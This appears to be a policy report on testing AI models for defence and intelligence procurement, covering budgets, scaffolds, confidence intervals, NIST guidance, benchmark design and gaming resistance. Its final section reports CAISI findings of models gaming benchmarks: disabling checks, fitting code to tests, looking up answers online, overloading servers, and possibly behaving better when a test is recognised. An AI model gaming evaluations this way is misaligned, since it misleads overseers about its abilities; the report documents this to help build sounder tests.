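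### How far the budget moves a score

An agent with a larger token budget can read more files, check its work and start again after a mistake. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues used Inspect at AISI to measure the effect of raising the budget from the level other testers normally allow to a much higher one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in score |
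|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

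The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already high. The FrontierMath result is shaky, since it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. The method was also generous, because models could submit up to 999 answers and any correct one counted. In half of the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was right. An intelligence analyst can't give that feedback, because the analyst doesn't know the answer. Without the feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points instead of 15.5.

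A low token budget can seriously understate a model's ability on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so testing every model with the same low budget can hide some of the progress between generations.

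None of the press accounts of the MYSTIC DEPOT request mentions a budget for test runs. The sensible budget depends on the job. A logistics officer who needs a fuel estimate in two minutes should look at the score from a short run, while an office worried about what an adversary could do with the same model needs the score from a very long one. AISI tests at several budgets and reports the whole curve, which takes more testing but serves both readers.

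### What "vendor-agnostic" can mean

An evaluator can avoid favouring any vendor by putting every model in the same scaffold or by letting each vendor supply its own best set-up. Both methods are fair in a sense, but they measure different things and can produce different winners.

With a common scaffold, any difference in the scores comes from the models or from chance. The test is also easier to repeat, and a rich vendor can't gain an advantage by having a team of engineers polish its entry. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models. A common scaffold is also the natural choice if the Pentagon intends to put a model into its own software, which wouldn't include the vendor's tools.

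But the same treatment can handicap some models, because companies train their models to work with particular tools and message formats. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own connection method and the one most harnesses use. A contractor who wrote one connection for every model could therefore rank MiniMax much lower without meaning to.

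Letting each vendor choose avoids this and shows what a user of the finished product would get. But it compares products, so a weaker model may score higher because its vendor built better software around it. Such a test is also harder to control. Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* notes that some agent tools adjust the model's reasoning effort themselves, in ways that an evaluator can't correct. An open model may also have no company to prepare an entry.

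It is unclear how much a model benefits from its vendor's own set-up. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, its vendor's scaffold, and in two others. On the larger set of tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the hardest tasks, it scored no higher in Claude Code.

DIU should match the test method to what an office is buying. An office buying a finished agent should test it as the vendor delivers it, and an office buying a model for a government system should test it in that system's scaffold. The harness is meant to serve many programmes, so it will need to do both. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run both a standard set-up and the company's own, and publish both scores. NAAIMES offers a useful rule for either case, which is that scoring should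 always be the same for everyone, while the strictness about prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test. It would also be sensible to set the same spending limit for all vendors, because otherwise a company could raise its score by using more tokens.

Ranking models on their own takes more work than ranking products. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They used a measure of reliability that goes from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same with other tasks and scaffolds of the same sort. For a ranking of models it is

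R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model, task)/t + V(model, scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

V(model) is the variation due to lasting differences between models. V(model, task) is the variation due to some models suiting particular tasks, and V(model, scaffold) is the equivalent for scaffolds. V(rest) is the remaining variation, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms but does not change V(model, scaffold)/s.

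Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete products, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the figure for models alone by no more than about 0.10. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. They also make scaffolds look more important than Liu and Han's results do, possibly because several of the nine benchmarks involve web browsing and other work for which scaffolds are less mature than for programming.

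Hardy and colleagues advise spreading tasks across benchmarks. With the same number of tasks, they project a reliability of 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. They also estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give an adequate ranking for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Savings of that size could matter a great deal for a harness that has to test every new model within a month.

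### Is a six-point lead real?

Suppose that model A gets 156 of 200 supply questions right, or 78 per cent, and model B gets 144, or 72 per cent. The 200 questions are a sample of all those that a test writer could have asked, and another 200 would give slightly different scores. The standard error (SE) expresses the typical size of this variation. If the two models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

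SE = √[(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)) / n] = √[(0.78 × 0.22 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 200] = 0.043

where pA and pB are the two scores and n is the number of questions in each set. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. A's lead is therefore 6 ± 8.5 points, or anything from −2.5 to 14.5. B might actually be the better model.

But A and B answered the same questions, and this calculation ignores that. Suppose both were right on 136 questions and both wrong on 36. These 172 questions say nothing about which model is better. On the remaining 28, A alone was right on 20 and B alone on 8. If b and c stand for those two numbers, the standard error for paired results is

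SE = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n] = √[(0.14 − 0.0036) / 200] = 0.026

A's lead is now 6 ± 5.1 points, so A is probably better, though perhaps by only about one point. McNemar's exact test, which Liu and Han use for single runs, supports the same conclusion. If each of the 28 questions had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6 per cent of the time.

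The extra precision requires only a record of which questions each model got right. A harness that stored just the two averages could not produce the second interval.

Detecting a smaller lead takes far more questions. If two models disagreed as often as A and B do, it would take about 600 questions for the interval around a 3-point lead to exclude zero. Liu and Han calculate that their set of 445 tasks would detect a true difference of about 5 points four times out of five, and that their 45 hard tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. A specialised office with 50 carefully written secret questions cannot distinguish two good models unless one is much better.

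A statistically significant difference can also disappear with more runs. In one of Liu and Han's runs, a model scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which was a statistically significant difference. The two scaffolds had been almost level in an earlier run of the same test, and across both runs the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. False positives become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still look different at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same convoy, a model that misreads the scenario may get all ten wrong, so the true interval is wider than the calculated one.

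### NIST's guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published a report on these statistics, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If model A gave the same 156 correct answers every time, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 78 per cent, with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy would still be 78 ± 5.7 per cent. The Pentagon will nearly always want to know generalized accuracy, since its officers will ask the model new questions.

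NIST also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. It often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. In a trial with 22 language models, it revealed a difference that the averages had hidden and that would matter to someone choosing a model. A set of models scored about 83 per cent on both word problems about tables and puzzles in formal logic. They tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but were less consistent on the logic puzzles.

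A separate draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark testing from start to finish. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the process into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, a week after companies' answers to DIU were due, so bidders could consult only the first version. The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft's structure but objected that it treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

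The NAAIMES guidance builds on this draft with more detail on getting the best performance out of a model. Anyone who adjusts prompts or settings should do so on different questions from those used for the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, although a smaller share for adjustment can be enough when the benchmark is large. Splitting a small benchmark this way makes the final result much less precise. If vendors tuned their set-ups on 150 of the 200 supply questions, 50 would remain for the final test, and A's lead would be 6 ± 10.2 points, assuming the same scores and rate of disagreement. A government that wants to let vendors tune their products therefore needs many more questions than one that tests every model in a common scaffold.

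NIST's most recent draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft, released for comment in August, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", the pieces of whatever the organisation wants to measure. For MYSTIC DEPOT, the framework would be most useful before the harness runs, when an agency has to decide whether an automated benchmark is the right test or it needs to watch people use the system.

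## Building benchmarks for government work

According to DefenseScoop, DIU's request lists these steps for writing the tests that a harness runs: requirements elicitation, task decomposition, input design, scoring criteria, baselines, validation, maintenance and "gaming resistance", which means stopping companies from raising their scores without improving their products.

An invented, unclassified example shows what the work involves. After a flood, a relief headquarters receives thirty field reports every evening about roads, bridges and fuel stocks. An AI assistant has to turn them into a one-page summary and flag any contradictions, such as a bridge listed as open to heavy trucks in report 7 but closed in report 22.

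### Requirements elicitation

Elicitation means learning from the people who do a job, and the people who depend on it, what the job requires. The benchmark team would spend a few evenings with the duty officer who now writes the summary, then interview the convoy planners who read it, since they may mention needs that the duty officer might not. For example, the planners might explain that they use the list of contradictions to choose the next day's routes. A missed contradiction can send twelve trucks to a closed bridge, while a false alarm leads only to a five-minute phone call.

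The product is a page or two that names the users, the decision they make and the errors they fear most, and defines the ability under test. Here, two reports contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same place at the same time.

Test writers often go wrong by starting from a broad ability such as "analytical reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks for language models. It found that 78 per cent included a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recommends testing military AI like a junior staff officer, on how well it interprets a commander's intent and copes with ambiguity. That is a useful starting point, but a grader can't score those abilities until someone describes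 what a good staff officer would hand in.

### Task decomposition

The team then splits the job into parts small enough to measure, and lists each part with its measure. The flood assistant must extract each claim with its place and time, recognise when two reports describe the same thing, decide whether the claims conflict, and present any conflict to the planner. If the assistant misses a contradiction because it treats "Mill Bridge" and "the northern crossing" as two different bridges, the measures show that it is weak at matching reports.

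A single total score would hide which abilities an assistant lacks. In 61 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the tested ability combined several others, and they advise measuring each one separately. The benchmark also needs to test the complete job, because an assistant might handle any two reports perfectly and still lose track of thirty.

Unrelated skills can affect the score too. If the assistant must return its findings in a strict file format, a formatting error looks like a missed contradiction. About 21 per cent of the reviewed benchmarks required structured answers. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting on its own or letting the model try again.

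### Input design

Inputs are what the system under test receives. For the flood benchmark, the team might prepare 40 packets of 30 reports each, with 200 planted contradictions in total. It would add decoys, such as a road that was closed on Monday and open on Wednesday, two bridges with similar names, or the same distance given in miles in one report and kilometres in another. Without decoys, an assistant that flagged almost everything would look excellent. The product is the packets and an answer key that lists the report numbers for each contradiction.

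Invented reports come with a complete answer key, but they tend to lack the spelling mistakes, gaps and local names found in real ones. With real reports, though, nobody knows for certain how many contradictions they contain. A sensible compromise is to take last year's real reports, remove anything sensitive and add contradictions.

Benchmark builders often make the mistake of using whatever material is at hand. Bean and colleagues found that 12 per cent of benchmarks took all their items from easily available data and another 27 per cent took some. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

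Some evidence suggests that benchmarks should test contradictions separately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 military scenarios from conflicts since 1945 for *WARBENCH* and had nine models recommend a course of action in each. They then replaced some of the facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. With 40 per cent of the facts affected, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same share of the information was missing instead, the score fell only to 0.74. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the other, which is what the convoy planners fear. No officers took the same test, so it is unclear how much of the loss a careful person would have avoided.

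### Scoring criteria

A scoring guide turns the planners' priorities into points. This one applies to each packet:

| What the grader checks | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted contradictions | Finds all of them | Misses one | Misses two or more |
| False alarms | Two or fewer | Three to five | Six or more |
| Report numbers | Correct for every flag | One wrong or missing | Several wrong or missing |
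| Presentation of conflicts | Always gives both versions | Usually gives both | Usually gives only one |
| Summary | The reports support every statement | One minor unsupported statement | An unsupported statement that could change a route |

An output passes if it scores at least 7 points and does not get a zero for contradictions or for the summary. Without the second condition, an assistant that missed several bridge closures could still score 8 points and pass.

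The team should also report recall (the share of planted contradictions found) and precision (the share of flags that are correct) across all the packets. Suppose an assistant raises 180 flags and 150 of them match planted contradictions. If there are 200 contradictions in total, its recall is 75 per cent and its precision is 83 per cent. A rival with 95 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision would cause about three needless phone calls an evening but miss 10 contradictions instead of 50. The planners would probably prefer the rival, although a simple average of recall and precision puts the first assistant slightly ahead.

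Many test writers score what is easy to score. Bean and colleagues found that 81 per cent of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a key. Exact matching works for report numbers but not for a summary, which somebody has to read and judge.

#### Agreement between graders

Two officers who judge the same summary will sometimes disagree. Suppose they both grade 200 outputs, each passes 100 of them, and they give the same verdict on 170, or 85 per cent. Some of this agreement is luck, because two people who passed outputs by tossing a coin would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

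κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Here po is the observed share of agreement and pe is the share expected by chance. Here, pe is 0.5 × 0.5 for both passing an output plus 0.5 × 0.5 for both failing it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The same 85 per cent agreement would be much weaker evidence of consistency if both officers passed 90 per cent of the outputs. They would then agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa would be only 0.17, a difference that a team would miss if it reported only the raw percentage.

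Pairs of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers averaged 0.52 on a closely related measure when they classified the same papers, so 0.70 is respectable. But the officers still disagree on 30 of the 200 verdicts. They should discuss those cases, reword the unclear parts of the guide and then grade a new sample.

#### Grading by another AI model

The headquarters will have a new model to test every few weeks, so it will be tempted to have an AI model do the grading. About 17 per cent of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used one for at least some of the scoring. AI graders are fast and cheap, but they have known biases towards longer answers, the answer they see first, and text they wrote themselves.

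AI graders are more reliable when they have a detailed guide. Li and colleagues compared five AI graders with human experts on 27 scenarios. The graders reached the same verdict as the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average when they followed checklists written by specialists in military law, and 71.1 per cent when they used their own judgement. With the checklists, they wrongly reported a legal violation in 6.2 per cent of the lawful plans, compared with 20 per cent without them. These percentages imply a sample of 13 lawful plans, so one mistake moves a grader's rate by almost eight points. In the main study, three of the nine models under test also served as the graders, which may have raised their scores.

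For the flood benchmark, officers could grade 60 outputs and calculate kappa between their verdicts and the AI grader's. If that kappa is clearly lower than the kappa between two officers, the AI grader is not ready. The team should also compare the verdicts separately for each product, because a grader can agree well with people overall and still grade one vendor's product too leniently.

### Baselines and saturation

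A vendor's average of 7.4 points out of 10 could be excellent or poor, depending on how the baseline models score. DIU wants open models as baselines, and they are well suited to the role because the government can keep copies and run them on any network for years. A vendor can withdraw a closed model at any time, and then nobody can run it on next year's packets.

The flood benchmark could have several baselines. The lowest might be a simple program that flags every pair of reports naming the same bridge. An assistant that does no better than this isn't worth buying. The higher baselines would be a small open model, then a strong open model, then the duty officer. The open models need well-written instructions and as much computing time as the products they are compared with, because a carelessly configured baseline can make products look better than they are.

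*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) reports such baselines for 973 four-option questions on US military doctrine and defence news. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Six small open models scored between 63 and 78 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 92 per cent. The test clearly separates weak models from strong ones, but GPT-5's score is hard to interpret because GPT-5 also helped select the questions. AI models wrote them, and GPT-5 decided which were valid and difficult enough to keep, so it may have removed some where it disagreed with the answer key. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 items from across the whole benchmark, which also has open-ended questions, and accepted all 400. But their standard allowed an item to fail one criterion, which could be factual correctness.

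Researchers call a test saturated when good systems all score close to full marks, so it no longer separates them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, scored 95.4 per cent, but the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored 89.6 per cent. The top eight models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, or roughly seven questions.

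The questions were probably too easy. AI models drafted each one from a single rule, and the correct option often closely follows the rule's wording. In three examples printed in the paper, the correct option is the longest. People checked every question, but mainly to confirm that the source text supported the answer and to remove violent content.

Near the top of the scale, the order of the models is mostly due to chance, and many of the remaining "errors" may be faults in the answer key. A saturated benchmark can still serve as a minimum requirement. If every assistant finds 98 per cent of the flood contradictions, the headquarters can choose the cheapest. To find the best one, it needs harder packets, perhaps with contradictions that appear only when the assistant combines three reports.

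Test writers can measure how well each item separates systems:

D = share of strong systems that pass − share of weak systems that pass

If 80 per cent of strong systems and 30 per cent of weak ones find a given contradiction, D is 0.50 and the item is useful. If the shares are 98 and 95 per cent, D is 0.03 and the item hardly affects the ranking. D is negative when weak systems do better than strong ones, usually because the item is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong.

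Choosing items this way can distort the test. Park and colleagues began with 8,163 questions, about half of them on defence news. After GPT-5 removed those it rated faulty or too easy, news made up only a third of the multiple-choice set. If most real contradictions in field reports are simple, a benchmark of hard ones will be good for ranking the assistants but will make them all look worse than they are. The team could keep a representative set and a difficult set and report a score for each.

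### Validation

Validation checks whether a score supports the conclusions people want to draw from it. The central idea is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can be perfectly repeatable and still lack construct validity. For example, counting the words in each flood summary would give the same result every time but would not measure anything about contradictions.

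The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest recent evidence on this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences for language model benchmarks and kept 445 after screening by keyword, by an AI model and by experts. A team of 29 reviewers then recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The exact percentages matter less than the general pattern, because most papers had a single main reviewer and the search excluded benchmarks that companies had released outside the conferences.

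This is one reason a high score on a general public benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model will do on a particular mission. Even a sound general benchmark usually covers different work. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. It has no packets of thirty reports, no local names for bridges and no penalty for leaving out a road closure. CSIS similarly points out that static question sets have clear answers and clean data, while an adversary in a real conflict tries to hide its intentions.

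Park and colleagues' results support this for models of similar strength. The six small open models they tested averaged between 61 and 64 per cent on general benchmarks, but their scores on multiple-choice defence questions differed by almost 15 points. The ranking also depended on the question format, with Tulu-3-8B first of the six on written answers about defence and last on multiple choice. GPT-5, however, was far ahead on both the general and the defence tests. General benchmarks can therefore help an office draw up a shortlist of models, but they are a poor guide to choosing between them.

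To validate the flood benchmark, the team could ask officers whether the packets contain the kinds of contradictions they saw last year. It could then run a high-scoring assistant and a low-scoring one on each evening's new reports for a month, while the duty officer kept doing the job. If the high scorer didn't miss fewer contradictions than the low scorer, the team would need to change the benchmark. The team could also read the failures, since a model that fails mostly on reports with unusual abbreviations may have trouble with vocabulary rather than reasoning. It could then write a short statement of what the score can and cannot be used for.

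The usual mistake is to claim that a benchmark measures more than it does. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. A vendor could make the same mistake by advertising the flood score as proof of skill in intelligence analysis.

### Maintenance

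A correct answer key can become wrong. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes an oral examination in which ChatGPT presented the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as a current Pentagon process, although it was out of date. The examiners noticed the error, but an automated grader using a key from before the change would have marked the answer correct.

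Each benchmark therefore needs an owner, a date for its next review, a version number and a record of changes. The flood team would correct faulty keys, replace packets when the headquarters adopted a new report form and add harder contradictions as the assistants improved. Some teams never update their tests, while others change them without telling anyone. After an unannounced change, a fall in score from 80 to 74 per cent might mean a worse assistant or a harder test. The team can tell which by running its open baseline models on both versions.

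### Published tests of strategy and foreign policy

Few public benchmarks cover the kind of judgement that senior officers and diplomats need. In a simple search of research preprints, CSIS found that about 2 per cent of benchmarking studies concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

At the US Army War College, Boyce and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with the oral examination that officers take after their core courses. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels questioned the models by voice, asking two or three questions from the official list of 12 and then impromptu ones. They graded each model on strategic thinking, communication and its use of course concepts. All four passed. Claude averaged 3.98 out of a possible 4.33, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38.

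The examiners could press a model on a weak answer, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. They found that ChatGPT kept returning to the same theory and that Gemini got worse as the session went on. But they were also partly grading the voice product. Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes, and Claude gave one panel opening answers of nine or ten minutes, while other models typically spoke for 30 to 60 seconds. There were only eight examiners, and all of them knew they were grading AI. One panel member, John Nagl, is a co-author of the paper, and Claude mentioned him in an answer about the thinkers behind US strategy in Iraq. The reported difference between Claude and the other models is statistically significant, but the calculation treats the 13 to 16 grades per model as independent, though they came from a handful of conversations. Claude came first with all three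 panels, so its lead is plausible, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what models tend to recommend. Postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three possible responses. Swapping country names turned these into 66,473 questions. Experts disagree about the right policy, so there was no answer key, and the researchers counted how often each of seven models chose each type of response.

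In the two-option escalation scenarios, three of the models advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports a similar pattern across eight models, which also gave France more escalatory advice. An analyst who used such a model for a war game could get a distorted picture of how the two sides would behave.

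This benchmark is less precise than its number of questions suggests, because thousands of them are the same few hundred situations with different countries. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their uncertainty from the scenarios, and found statistically significant differences between models only for escalation. The answer options also affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use it, but usually chose to threaten force when that was an option. A government using the benchmark to select a model would first have to make a political decision about how readily the model should recommend force.

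### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for continuous benchmarking before DIU issued its request. The plan builds on a pilot that the Pentagon began with the company Scale AI in February 2024. It would replace one-off tests, often led by vendors, with a permanent programme.

| | Federation's proposal | MYSTIC DEPOT request, as reported |
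|---|---|---|
| Leadership | CDAO, working with DIU and a council of federal chief AI officers | DIU and ODNI |
| Who develops the tests | Mainly government staff | A company, which also supplies training materials |
| Central store of benchmarks and results | Yes, under CDAO | Not mentioned |
| Role in buying | Vendors take part in tests before a contract award | Not mentioned |
| Retesting | Throughout a system's life | Continuous, as companies release models |
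| Settings | Simulations for particular regional commands | Unclassified, secret and top secret work |
| Money | An extra $10 million for testing and research | Not mentioned |

The plans share many features, including deliberate attacks on the systems under test and trials of people working with AI. The main difference is that the Federation wants buyers to use the results, so it would add benchmarking to the platforms through which the Pentagon already buys AI and train procurement officers to read the scores. The central store would also be a useful addition to MYSTIC DEPOT, because one command could adapt another's test, for example one for contradictory reports, instead of writing its own. The request goes further on classified work and, through ODNI, includes the intelligence agencies, which have no specific role in the Federation's plan.

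The Federation warns that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions of dollars. Expert time may be an even tighter limit. Li and colleagues spent three to five hours checking and annotating each of their 136 scenarios, or roughly 400 to 700 hours for one benchmark. An extra $10 million would pay for many such hours, but most people with the knowledge and clearances needed for top secret benchmarks are analysts and officers who already have full-time jobs.

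## Keeping benchmark scores from being gamed

To provide the "gaming resistance" that DIU asked for, a company must address at least four reasons a score can be misleadingly high. Test questions may have leaked into the model's training data. The vendor may have tuned its product to the test, or entered ten versions and advertised the best result. The model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would at work. These problems need different remedies, and most of the problems can arise even when a vendor acts in good faith.

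### Leaked test questions

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where researchers usually post their benchmarks for others to use. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

Suppose that an assistant can truly solve 60 per cent of the questions in a 200-question test but has memorised a fifth of them. It gets all 40 memorised questions right, plus 60 per cent of the other 160, which is 96. Its score is 136 out of 200, or 68 per cent. As a formula,

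S = m + (1 − m)p = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68

where S is the score, m is the memorised share and p is the true success rate. This assumes that the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest. An honest rival that solves 65 per cent would lose to this assistant by 3 points. The same leak would raise a true 90 per cent only to 92, so leaks help weak products most.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out word for word, with its options and the correct answer. None of that text was in the input, so it was almost certainly in the model's training data.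 Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80 per cent of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 0.8 per cent of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is very harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. In the published results, ERNIE scored 91 per cent on GSM8K as a whole and between 86 and 87 per cent on the questions it had not reproduced. The leak may therefore have added only about 5 points to its GSM8K score, whereas the correction removes 74. The 5-point estimate is too low if ERNIE also memorised questions that it did not write out.

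Leaks matter for MYSTIC DEPOT's baselines too, because if an open model had memorised a public benchmark, products that had not would look worse than they are. Testers can at least run this kind of check on open models, since they control how those models generate text.

Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data is not enough because, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out, paraphrases, online discussions and fragments of solutions can remain and lead a model to the answer. The safest remedy is to write new questions and keep them private. This takes a lot of expert time, and the government would have to repeat the work whenever a set leaked.

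A smaller private set can be used to check an older one, but even 200 questions can be too few. With 200 old and 200 new questions, the assistant in the example would score about 68 per cent on the old set and 60 per cent on the new one. The difference is 8 ± 9.4 points, so a tester could not rule out chance even though a fifth of the old test had leaked. Each set would need at least 275 questions for the tester to rule out chance as the cause of a gap that size.

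### Tuning to the test

A vendor can raise its score without seeing the actual questions. If its engineers know that the flood benchmark uses packets of thirty reports with planted contradictions, they can generate thousands of similar packets and train the assistant on them. Some of this is legitimate, because the practice may well make the assistant better at reading flood reports. But the score misleads the buyer when the assistant learns patterns that hold only in the test, for instance that the planted contradictions nearly always concern bridges.

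MaxxBench, a benchmark by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, tests for this by altering 89 software tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. It changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the scoring to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5. Some of each drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. Scores from programmers who had seen neither version would help show how much.

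Entering many versions of a product can raise its best score even without any tuning. If ten equally good versions average 72 per cent, and chance moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the best of the ten will typically score between 76 and 77 per cent. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that OpenAI, Meta and Google could test multiple variants in ways that gamed the rankings on chatbot arenas, websites that rank models by users' votes.

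The continuous testing that DIU wants would let vendors try the same benchmark many times. A company that releases a model every month would get twelve scores a year and could learn a little from each about what the government rewards. DIU could require the harness to log every submission and report all the scores. DIU could also keep a set of altered tasks for a single final run, and tell vendors only which broad band their score fell into. Bands would make it harder, though, for an honest vendor to notice a technical fault, such as a host that cuts replies short.

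The work needed to alter a task depends on its subject. A program could easily change the place names and dates in a flood packet and move its contradictions. Altering a software task takes more work because it needs a new reference solution and new tests, and somebody has to check that both work.

### Flaws in the scoring

Automatic scoring checks for something that usually goes along with success, such as a program passing a set of tests, so a model can sometimes satisfy the check without doing the job. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call this cheating whenever it undermines the measurement, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. They used an AI tool to search the records of CAISI's earlier agent tests for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case.

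| Benchmark | How models got credit | Share of test records (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (known software vulnerabilities) | Overloaded the target server instead of using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

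The CVE-Bench figure is the most worrying because the benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. One badly designed task can distort the score on a small specialised test, the kind a secret office is most likely to have. Failed attempts to game the tests were much more common than successful ones. According to CAISI, all 14 models it checked tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none of the guesses worked. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be a poor guide to current models.

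Unlike contamination in training, looking up answers during a test can help a model that was finished before anyone wrote the benchmark. The simplest defence is to cut off internet access. CAISI reports that when Scale AI, a company that also tests models, blocked one website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent. An air-gapped harness has this protection automatically. But if the analysts who will use the product have web search, a test without it leaves out part of the job.

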